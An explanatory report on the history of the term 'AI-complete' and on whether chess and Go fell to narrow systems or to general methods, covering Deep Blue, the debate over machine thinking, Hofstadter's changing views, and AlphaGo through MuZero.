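# Were tasks once thought to need general intelligence beaten by narrow systems or by general models?

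## What did it mean to call a task AI-complete, and what are the two readings of the record?

AI-complete is an informal label that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) give to a task when they believe that only a system with general, human-level intelligence could do it. The standard example is understanding ordinary language. Other tasks, especially chess, rarely got the label but were also expected to need general intelligence. Machines have since matched or beaten people at many of these tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, whereas a single large language model today can translate, answer questions and pass tests of common sense. Which kind of system it took matters to anyone who hopes to get superhuman help with particular problems without building general AI.

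### Where the term came from

The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how fast the computing time grows as the input gets longer. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick procedure can rewrite every other problem in the class as an instance of it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. People who called a task AI-complete were making a similar claim about intelligence, that solving that one task would amount to solving all of AI.

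The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo is usually credited with coining "AI-complete" in the 1980s, but the evidence is thin. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) repeats the claim on the authority of an online encyclopedia. The term was in use by 1987, when Erik Mueller's doctoral dissertation on programs that daydream called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and explained that a solution to any one problem in AI would solve all the others. Taken literally, that definition covers every problem in the field, including chess. Mallery's *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988) was more careful. It applied the term to natural language processing, arguing that a full solution would require a full solution to AI, and expected a series of ever better partial systems before then.

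The Jargon File's *AI-complete* entry, which Eric Raymond added to that glossary of programmers' slang in 1991, more bluntly defines such a problem as "just too hard". Its two examples are building a system that can see as well as a human and one that can understand and speak a language as well as a human. According to the entry, both look like separate modules, but every attempt so far has failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seem to require. A later edition repeats the sentence about failed attempts, with the date changed from 1991 to 2003.

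The fullest list of AI-complete areas comes from Stuart Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1992 and revised later in the decade. He called an area AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program, and he included natural language, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, learning, vision and robotics. He gave a short argument for each. On language, he argued that people have put virtually all human knowledge into words, or could, and that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. On learning, he argued that the ultimate learning machine would learn to be generally intelligent, and asked why anyone would build an intelligent system when they could build a learner and send it to school. On robotics, he argued that a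 robot has to solve problems and learn to cope with new circumstances, so robotics is AI-complete too.

Other writers added machine translation, working out which sense of a word a sentence intends, commonsense planning and, eventually, driving. Yampolskiy's catalogue of published candidates also includes dreaming and foreign policy. By then the term had moved far from complexity theory, and *AI-Complete* (Alex_Altair and Costanza R, 2012), a short reference entry for AI alignment researchers, acknowledged that people mostly use it to convey how hard a problem feels.

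### Could anyone prove that a task is AI-complete?

Yampolskiy tried to put the mathematics back. His definition starts from a Human Oracle, an imaginary function that can compute whatever any human mind can compute. Call a problem an AI problem if the Human Oracle can solve it. An AI problem is then AI-complete if a fast procedure can convert every other AI problem into an instance of it. ("Fast" here means polynomial time: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.)

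He offered a proof that the Turing Test, in which a machine must answer a judge's questions as a human would, is AI-complete under this definition. Any problem that the Human Oracle can solve can be written as the judge's question, with the solution as the expected answer, so every AI problem can become a Turing Test question. He then argued that a perfect question-answering system could pass the Turing Test if questions could refer back to earlier ones. He also argued that a perfect speech-understanding system could answer any question, because text-to-speech software can read the question aloud. Chess is not AI-complete, because a starting position on a standard board can encode only a limited amount of information.

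So in a sense some tasks have been proved AI-complete, but these proofs show much less than the term suggests. The Turing Test is complete because the judge may ask anything, so it includes every other problem from the start. The Human Oracle is a black box, defined by which questions it answers and not by how it answers them, so an impossibly large look-up table would serve as well as a mind. Someone who called translation AI-complete in 1990 meant that a translator would have to be intelligent, and converting one problem into another could not establish that.

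Proving that one practical task converts into another also requires knowing what counts as a correct answer to each. Shapiro pointed out that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a *person* understands a language, so there can be none for a program either. Yampolskiy left translation, vision and commonsense knowledge among the conjectures, and his method looks unlikely to work for translation. A translator can put "What is the thousandth prime number?" into perfect French without knowing the answer, so it is hard to see how a perfect translator, used only as a translator, would solve arithmetic.

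The definition that best fits actual usage may be one that Yampolskiy quotes from a 2003 paper on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. Luis von Ahn and his co-authors called an AI problem hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution will be hard to find. This definition relies partly on expert opinion, which can be wrong.

### Two claims in one word

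Shapiro's passage on vision combines two claims in one sentence. He wrote that if we take "interpreting" an image broadly enough, general intelligence may be needed to do it, and correct interpretation implies general intelligence.

If a task needs general intelligence, a builder without general AI will fail, so there is little point in attacking the task by itself. The Jargon File entry leans toward this view, since it says the solution "presupposes" the synthesis of human-level intelligence. A different claim is that whatever solves the task will thereby be generally intelligent. On this view, whoever builds a machine that sees as people see will have built a general intelligence, so a researcher can work toward general AI by working on vision. Shapiro held this view and described researchers in each area as attacking the entire AI problem from their own direction. The two claims imply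 nearly opposite advice for a young researcher.

But both rule out a machine that performs the task without being generally intelligent, so one such machine is enough to refute them. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue refuted this, whether the prediction was about how such a program would be built or about what the finished program would be.

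A general system's success is less conclusive. When such a system is the first to do a task, the result is compatible with both claims, because a narrower system might also have done it if someone had built one.

Defenders of the label can define the task more broadly, as Shapiro's phrase "broadly enough" suggests. If vision means telling a questioner anything that any person could tell them about any picture, then programs that sort photographs into categories are not counterexamples to his claim. But the claim then becomes close to true by definition and has little to do with the tasks that engineers work on. Yampolskiy drew a similar line in question answering. He argued that questions that depend on earlier ones made the problem AI-complete, while stand-alone questions were already within reach of machines like IBM's Watson, which had just performed well against human champions of the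 quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

People have long stopped counting tasks as AI once machines can do them, and Shapiro noted that AI "is left with only its failures" as a result. His example was SAINT, James Slagle's program of the early 1960s, which was the first to solve calculus integrals at the level of first-year students. It was an AI project at the time, but many people no longer regard its far stronger commercial successors as products of AI research. A fair test of an AI-completeness claim therefore has to use the task as people described it before the machine succeeded.

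### Narrow systems, general models and general methods

A *narrow system* is a finished system that performs one task, or a small family of tasks, and can't do others without being rebuilt or retrained. A *general model* is a single trained model that performs many unrelated tasks on request. "General" here refers to breadth, not human-level intelligence, and a general model may be poor at much of what it attempts.

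A *general method* is a procedure for building systems that works for many tasks, even if each resulting system does only one. Expert systems, the best-known AI products of the 1980s, show how a general method can yield narrow systems. As Mallery described the method, engineers interview a specialist, write down what the specialist knows as rules (*if* these symptoms, *then* suspect this disease), and give the rules to a program that chains them into conclusions. Builders used this method in both medicine and commerce. Medical systems showed some promise, but doctors did not act on a diagnosis without checking it first, and nearly all the successes came outside medicine, typically in commercial uses where failures did little harm. Each system contained between 300 and 15,000 rules about a small part of one field, and a moderately complex one took about two years to build. The systems failed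 abruptly in situations their programmers had not anticipated, a fault that AI researchers call brittleness. A team that had finished a medical system had to start interviewing again to build a geological one.

Modern systems mostly acquire their abilities through training instead of interviews with experts. A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training means giving the formula an example, comparing its output with the desired one, and adjusting the numbers so that the next output is a little closer. For a long time, developers usually started from random numbers and trained on examples of a single task, such as sentences paired with their translations, which produced a narrow system.

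In *pretraining*, developers train a network on a large and broad body of data before they have chosen any particular task. With text, the network usually learns to predict the next word. To do this well across encyclopedias, novels, computer code and internet arguments, it has to pick up a good deal of grammar, facts and habits of reasoning, because these all help with the prediction. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the pretrained network on data, typically far less of it, for a particular task or behaviour. Developers might fine-tune a pretrained model on film reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable, and get a system that only sorts reviews. They might also fine-tune the same model on examples of people's instructions and good responses to them, and get an assistant that attempts almost anything. People disagree about whether the review-sorter is narrow or general, since it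 does one thing but draws on broad training to do it.

### The two readings

On the *narrow reading*, the experts overestimated the tasks. They saw that people use general intelligence to play chess or answer quiz questions and concluded that a machine would need it too, but engineers found another way. Shapiro's account of task-oriented AI allows for this, since it permits any technique that gets the job done, including ones that generally intelligent entities would probably not use. Chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* are the usual examples. A supporter of this reading can grant that general models now translate and answer questions very well, but say that people use them for convenience, because one model that does a thousand jobs is cheaper to maintain than a thousand models. On this view, narrow systems could have done each job with enough effort.

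On the *general reading*, the tasks fall into two groups. Specialized machines succeeded at board games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner. Language, translation and common sense are not bounded in this way, because almost any fact about the world might matter to the next sentence, and machines succeeded at them only after developers pretrained models on very broad data. If this reading is correct, people who called these tasks AI-complete were right that they needed breadth but wrong that they needed human-level intelligence.

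Mallery argued for a version of this in 1988, well before there was evidence to decide it. He thought it was harder to build depth in one domain and then widen out than to start broad and deepen, because depth in one domain came from tricks that did not carry over to the next. He admitted that the broad approach had few successes, and the broad systems he had in mind manipulated symbols, so he was not foreseeing today's language models. Yampolskiy's judgement that chess is not AI-complete came fifteen years after Deep Blue, so it still deserves less credit as a forecast than Mallery's argument.

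The narrow reading is right about a task if the first system to reach human level at it was trained on that task alone. The general reading gains support if specialized systems stalled for years and performance then jumped when developers built on a pretrained model. It gains more if an ablation (removing one component and measuring how much performance drops) shows that the jump disappears without the pretraining. If a specialist catches up later, the finished system never needed breadth, but breadth may still have been needed to build it if the specialist learned from a general model's outputs. A general model's success cannot by itself prove that breadth was necessary, so the general reading has to rest on a pattern of specialist failures, which is weaker support than a single counterexample gives the narrow reading.

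The cases people usually cite are not a random sample of tasks, either. Most are famous because a company staged a match or somebody made a bold prediction. If Shapiro was right that solved problems drop out of AI, less publicized successes like SAINT's are missing from the count, so it probably understates how often narrow systems have won.

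## Why was master-level chess expected to need general intelligence, and what did Deep Blue show?

Chess is the clearest example of a narrow system succeeding at a task once thought to need general intelligence. Several well-known researchers expected that a champion program would need general intelligence or would reveal how human thinking works. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, then beat the world champion. But it is easy to exaggerate how common that expectation was. A design for a program that would only play chess was in print by 1950, and one of the researchers who tied chess most closely to human thought also forecast a computer champion within ten years.

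### What people expected

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who developed an early chess program in the 1950s, wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". On this view, chess draws on the same abilities as other hard thinking, so a program that played well would have to have those abilities, even if it only played chess.

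In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book on minds, music and mathematical logic, Hofstadter speculated that machines might one day beat every human at chess, but that they would not be "exclusively chess programs". They would have general intelligence and be as moody as people, and one might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allowed that hindsight might be fooling him.

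One reason to expect that master-level chess would need general intelligence was that a machine could not calculate every possible continuation. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply produce roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a forty-move game has about 10^120 continuations. A machine checking one continuation every millionth of a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon also described an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud about a position. One master considered 44 positions in total before deciding. It was natural to conclude that the master's skill lay in knowing where to look, and that a machine would need the same kind of understanding.

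Shannon himself drew a different conclusion and proposed a program for an ordinary general-purpose computer that would look a few moves ahead and estimate who was winning. He wrote that a special computer with a "chess organ" in place of its arithmetic unit would be ideal but too expensive. He warned against modelling the program on human thinking. Because computers are fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition, he thought they should use more "brutal calculation" than people do, with a little selection to limit the moves considered. In this report's terms, he was proposing a narrow system built by a general method, since he hoped the techniques would carry over to other problems, including translation, routing telephone calls and logical deduction.

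It is less clear whether Simon thought chess needed general intelligence. In 1957 he and Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. The passage, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), mentions computers that each did a particular job, such as designing electric motors or playing checkers, so Simon and Newell seem to have had a dedicated chess program in mind. But they expected it to play selectively, as people do. The forecast was thirty years early and wrong about the method. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report from February 1996, Simon admitted he had not understood that brute force, more than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. Yet in a 1998 exchange of emails with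 Rapaport, he called the predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again. That is generous to the chess forecast, although he was right that a digital computer would become champion.

### How Deep Blue picked a move

Early chess programs mostly tried to imitate human thinking, according to Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips. In the late 1970s a program called Chess 4.5 suggested that raw speed might work better, and in the early 1980s Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, became the first program to reach national master level. Cray Blitz, another strong program, at first discarded unpromising moves in every position. Its programmers gave this up when they got a faster computer, because the time saved was often not worth the risk of discarding a good move. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, a survey from 1991, many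 people in AI were still reluctant to accept that deeper search could make up for missing knowledge.

Deep Blue's basic procedure was *tree search*: it looked ahead by working through possible moves and replies. In a small example from Shannon, White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores each of the nine resulting positions from White's point of view, in units of roughly a pawn. Black will pick whichever reply is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only as much as the position after Black's best reply. Those values are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. A deeper search repeats this reasoning, called *minimax*, from the end of the search back to the present position, taking the highest score when it is White's turn and the lowest when it is Black's.

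Most of the work in a search like this is unnecessary. Once the program knows that one move guarantees White +1, if the first reply it tries to another move brings the score down to −7, it can abandon that move without looking at the remaining replies. This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*. It never changes the answer, and it works best when the program tries good moves first. Hsu wrote that with good ordering, a program can look about twice as far ahead for the same effort.

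A search that stops at a fixed depth can also misjudge a position. If the last move examined is queen takes queen, the program will score the position as a queen ahead, although the opponent is about to recapture. So Deep Blue continued past the normal limit with captures, and under some conditions with checks and escapes from check, until the position settled. It also searched sequences of forcing moves much further. In the 1997 match, the ordinary search reached about 12 *plies* (a ply is one move by one player), while the extended lines reached about 40.

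The scores came from an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates who is winning. Shannon's sample formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Deep Blue's formula was far more elaborate, with features such as pinned pieces, control of squares, pawns with a clear run to promotion and trapped pieces. To judge the safety of a king that had not yet castled, it scored castling on each side and staying in the centre, then combined the three scores according to how easy and how safe each option was. People chose all of these features by hand, with advice from grandmasters, and the team could adjust the weight of each one, as it did between games in 1997.

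Most of the speed came from custom hardware. The 1997 machine had 30 processors controlling 480 chess chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, all 30 searched the resulting positions four plies further, and the chips searched the last four. Each chip contained an 8-by-8 grid of circuits representing the chessboard. To find captures, the pieces' circuits all sent out attack signals at once, and the grid selected the most valuable target and then the least valuable piece that could take it. Each chip processed 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process one position.

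Hsu estimated the machine's theoretical peak at about a billion positions a second and its sustained speed at 200 million, or nearly 40 billion in three minutes. In 2002, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu published a fuller account that gives a lower average for the match, 126 million a second in searches longer than a minute. The often-repeated 200 million is therefore closer to the machine's speed in quiet positions than to its average.

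For some positions Deep Blue did not need to search. Its opening book, which grandmasters compiled by hand, held about 4,000 positions, according to the 2002 account, and Deep Blue could also use statistics from 700,000 games between strong players. For endgames, it had databases giving the correct result of every position with five or fewer pieces.

### The two matches

Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion under normal time limits. The score was level after four games, but by then Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily to take the match 4–2. He lost the rematch in New York 3½–2½, resigning the sixth game on 11 May 1997.

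Deep Blue's win surprised people who knew both chess and computers. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott admitted telling his students only a year earlier that computers were many years away from challenging the best players. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had also expected Kasparov to win easily. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he wrote that Kasparov had prepared poorly and had not understood the machine's weaknesses, but that only the date of a computer's victory had been in doubt.

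Six games are not much evidence about who was stronger. On the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score, Kasparov was rated about 2815 and Deep Blue's result corresponded to a rating of about 2875. Hsu did not take the second figure very seriously, because this version of the machine never played anyone else. A smaller version scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, who averaged in the high 2500s, so Deep Blue was at least close to the top human level. Hofstadter's prediction was about a program that could beat *anyone*, so one narrow win over one player did not strictly refute it, but later chess programs settled the question. According to Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, they now play at about 3600, and although engine ratings don't compare exactly with human ones, no human player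 is anywhere near them.

Writing after the 1996 match, Davis agreed that events had disproved Hofstadter's prediction, but argued that they had also shown Hofstadter to be right about something deeper. In Davis's view, Kasparov won because he could step outside the game, notice what kind of opponent he was facing and exploit it, which Deep Blue could not do. Davis expected later machines to win without this ability.

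After studying what went wrong in 1996, Hsu's team designed Deep Blue's new chip so that they could correct how it evaluated positions between games, and they did so during the 1997 match. The side that beat Kasparov therefore included the general intelligence of several engineers and grandmasters. Hofstadter's prediction was still wrong, because it was about the program, and human intelligence goes into building every machine. But Deep Blue is a slightly less pure example of a narrow system winning than it is usually presented as, because people did some of the adapting during the match.

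### Speed or knowledge?

People often say that Deep Blue won by brute force. Campbell had encouraged that view three weeks after the 1996 match, when the journalist John Horgan interviewed the team for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Campbell said nobody in the mid-1950s would have guessed that playing close to the champion's level would require searching 100 million positions a second. Hoane added that techniques for imitating human judgement had "failed miserably".

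Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata concluded that most of Deep Blue's improvement between the first match and its 1997 victory came from chess knowledge rather than speed. Its speed had roughly doubled, but with pruning, each extra ply multiplied the work by four or five, so the doubling added less than half a ply of depth. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters watching saw a marked change in its play, above all that it now treated different kinds of position differently.

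They were guessing at the machine's design from outside, but Hsu's account two years later largely supports them. After 1996 the team decided to put as much adjustable chess knowledge onto the chip as possible and to treat speed as secondary. The team could have made the system two to four times faster with more work on the software, but spent the effort on knowledge instead.

Early in 1997, a hardware fault left a single Deep Blue chip running at 7 to 14 percent of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a desktop PC. With speed roughly equal, the chip won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs. Ten games is a small sample, and the chip may also have searched more cleverly, but its wins clearly did not come from a tenfold advantage in speed. Speed and knowledge both mattered against Kasparov. A chip with the same knowledge running at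 PC speed would probably not have beaten him, and the faster 1996 machine had lost to him because its knowledge had gaps.

Deep Blue was still a narrow system, because its knowledge of king safety and pawn structure was useless outside chess. Simon and Munakata pointed out that it had much more knowledge relative to the size of its subject than most AI systems did. They thought the next step should be programs that learn such patterns for themselves, since people could not go on writing them by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this twenty years later by playing against itself.

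In a 1997 review for *Science*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected that competitions had turned computer chess into a race when it should have been a way of studying intelligence. He compared the field to what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies.

This was a fair description of IBM's motives. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the team, told Horgan that "This chess project is not AI" and that its purpose was to learn how to use parallel computers. McCarthy also assumed that a slower, more human-like approach would have taught researchers more, but decades of attempts to imitate how humans select moves had produced weaker programs and no theory of thought that others could build on. His point about transfer was better. In a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming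 wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he observed that chess programs depend on the move tree not branching too much. A method that relies on this will fail where there are many more choices at each turn, and Hsu accepted this in 1999. He thought the skills behind Deep Blue might carry over to shogi (Japanese chess), but that Go might remain beyond computers for some time.

### Was Deep Blue intelligent?

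In 1950, Shannon foresaw the argument that broke out in 1996 and 1997. He wrote that most people thought skilful chess required thinking, so a successful chess machine would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

After Deep Blue's first win in 1996, Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He did not think less of Kasparov, but said a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. The philosopher John Searle was more dismissive. He argued that chess is mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move, so a machine that beats us at it matters no more than a pocket calculator. Searle thought that human intelligence required consciousness, which a machine would not gain by playing chess well.

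Simon was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking. He held that thinking meant recognizing patterns and searching selectively, and Deep Blue did both, though in different proportions from a human player.

McDermott's reply is the most useful because he separated two arguments that others ran together. He agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to be really intelligent, since it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Davis made the same point with harder examples, noting that the machine could not even answer "What is checkmate?". But McDermott rejected the popular argument that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all because it searched millions of positions "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will have to build it out of small steps that are not intelligent themselves, and that brain cells are presumably just as blind. Grandmasters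 cannot learn how they play by introspection, because they are unaware of most of what their minds do. If much of their skill comes from comparing a position with 10,000 they have studied, a computer doing the same would look just as mechanical. McDermott called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent.

McDermott also used the aircraft comparison, but to make the opposite point. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had compared flying to playing chess and flapping to thinking, while McDermott compared flying to thinking and flapping to the human way of thinking. They disagreed about whether "thinking" means a result or a particular process that produces it, which a chess match can't settle.

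If Deep Blue was narrow, then world-class chess does not require general intelligence, whether the machine had a little intelligence, as McDermott thought, or none, as Searle thought. Campbell took much the same position in 1996 when he said that playing chess had no bearing on whether computers could think. In the 2026 interview that Friedel excerpted, Kasparov said that chess had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, while things any toddler can do, such as walking or recognizing a face, had proved extraordinarily hard. Chess was easy only by comparison, since Deep Blue's win came 47 years after Shannon's paper.

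### Hofstadter after language models

In 1996 Hofstadter stopped counting chess as a lofty activity but still counted music and literature, because he thought they involved mortality, resignation and joy and chess did not. He said he would find it terrible if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level. Having made this distinction, he could give up his prediction about chess without changing the rest of his view of the mind.

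His first public response to large language models was similar. In a June 2022 essay for *The Economist*, he described asking OpenAI's GPT-3 nonsensical questions and getting confident nonsense in reply. He concluded that the model did not understand what it was saying and was unaware of this.

A year later, Hofstadter's view had changed. In a 2023 interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing and that he expected machines to eclipse humans soon. He had long believed that a mind depends on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, so he was surprised that anything resembling deep thought could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction for each word it produces. When Deep Blue won, he had decided that chess needed less thought than he had supposed. He no longer dismissed machines' command of language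 in that way, and thought he might have been wrong about what thinking requires.

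## Was Go beaten by a narrow system or by a general method?

Go was beaten by a narrow system. Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which defeated one of the world's strongest players in 2016 but could play only Go. Over the next three years, DeepMind developed its approach into a general method that also produced superhuman players of chess and shogi and very strong players of video games. But each network still played only the game it was trained on.

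### Why the chess approach failed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives the number of legal moves in a Go position as about 250, compared with 35 in chess. Checking every sequence of four moves therefore means examining about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

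Evaluating positions was a bigger obstacle. A formula like Deep Blue's can start by counting pieces, but in Go all the stones are alike. A stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which can depend on stones far across the board and stay unsettled for dozens of moves. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in games, no scientist found hand-written rules of thumb that worked. Without such rules, a deeper search only reaches more positions that the program cannot evaluate.

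In 1997, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a journalist, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and added that it might take even longer. The journalist repeated the forecast almost twenty years later in a New York Times article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. AI specialists were also cautious. Even in 2015, many people thought a win over a professional was at least ten years away.

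Some people also expected Go to reveal more about human thought than chess had. David Fotland, who wrote the commercial program The Many Faces of Go, said that a strong Go program would teach researchers more about "making computers think like people" than a strong chess program would (New York Times, quoted in Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*, 2002). ChessBase's *Forget chess* quoted the same remark but disagreed, expecting a number-crunching solution to come first, as it had in chess.

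Go programs first improved greatly when they stopped trying to evaluate unfinished positions directly. A finished game of Go is easy to score, so a program can play thousands of games from a position to the end, using quick and partly random moves for both sides. If White wins most of these *playouts*, the position probably favours White. *Monte Carlo tree search* combines playouts with lookahead, spending more of them on moves that have done well so far. Programs using it reached strong amateur level. One of them, Fuego, had a professional named Chou in serious trouble in August 2009, though not in an even game on the full board. Its developers wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that the program knew nothing about Go beyond the basic rules.

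### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind first trained a *policy network* to predict the next move of strong human players, using 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server. The network took in the board as if it were an image and gave each legal move a probability. It predicted the human's move in 57 percent of positions it had not seen before, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier result from another group.

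The team then improved a copy of this network by *self-play*. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game, training made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from the results of its actions instead of from correct examples. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games. Without looking ahead, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

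The team next trained a *value network* to estimate who would win from a given position. Nobody had managed to write such an evaluation function for Go by hand. When trained on complete human games, the network memorized them instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. The team fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. Its errors on new positions were then almost as small as its errors on the training positions.

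AlphaGo used these networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation started from the current position and followed the moves that scored highest on Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 40 percent starts with a bonus proportional to 0.4, but after nine visits this falls to 0.04, and the search will keep choosing the move only if its results are good. The search could therefore ignore most of the 250 legal moves without permanently ruling any out.

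When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it with the value network and with one fast playout, and averaged the two. It then updated its value estimate (Q) for every move along the path. When its time ran out, it played the move it had visited most. The version that used both evaluations won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one.

The policy network that imitated humans guided the search, even though the version trained by self-play was the better player. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

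A single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a larger version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The score was 4–1, according to a University of Alberta course timeline.

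AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, so ChessBase was wrong to expect brute force to win first. Fotland was closer to being right, since AlphaGo depended on recognizing patterns. But it also needed a great deal of computing power, and researchers learned little from it about how people recognize patterns.

### What the successors removed

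AlphaGo still depended on human games for training, and its designers had given it some hand-made descriptions of the board. AlphaGo Zero used neither. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explained in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it started with random play and learned only from games against itself. It also dropped the playouts and combined the policy and value networks into one.

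The method works because search improves on the network's first guess. In each position the network produces move probabilities **p** and an estimate *v* of who will win. The tree search uses these to look ahead, and arrives at better move probabilities **π**. At the end of the game the program also knows the real result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

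(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from what the search found. The third discourages very large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ, which helps prevent memorization. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

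After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 of Google's AI chips to its opponent's 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had a similar design but used human games and hand-made features, and it had won 60–0 online against the strongest professionals.

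AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 result was due partly to a better network design, not just to removing the human games. Two changes to the design were each worth about 600 Elo points in a separate test. For a fairer comparison, the team trained a second network with the same design on human moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

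*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, shogi and Go with almost identical settings. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. This is not true in chess, where pawns move in one direction, so AlphaZero did not use this symmetry. About 5,000 AI chips generated the self-play games, and 64 newer ones trained the networks. DeepMind tested AlphaZero in matches of 100 games, at one minute a move.

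| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs built much like Deep Blue. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, so a different setup might have narrowed AlphaZero's winning margin. The Go result was less impressive than it looks because AlphaZero did not play the much stronger version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

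AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search used them to determine which moves were legal, which position each move would lead to and when the game was over. MuZero's search uses a learned model instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero converts a position into a list of numbers and learns a function that turns that list and a possible move into a new list. The lists don't have to describe a board, because training only requires that they lead to good predictions of the next moves, the winner and any points scored.

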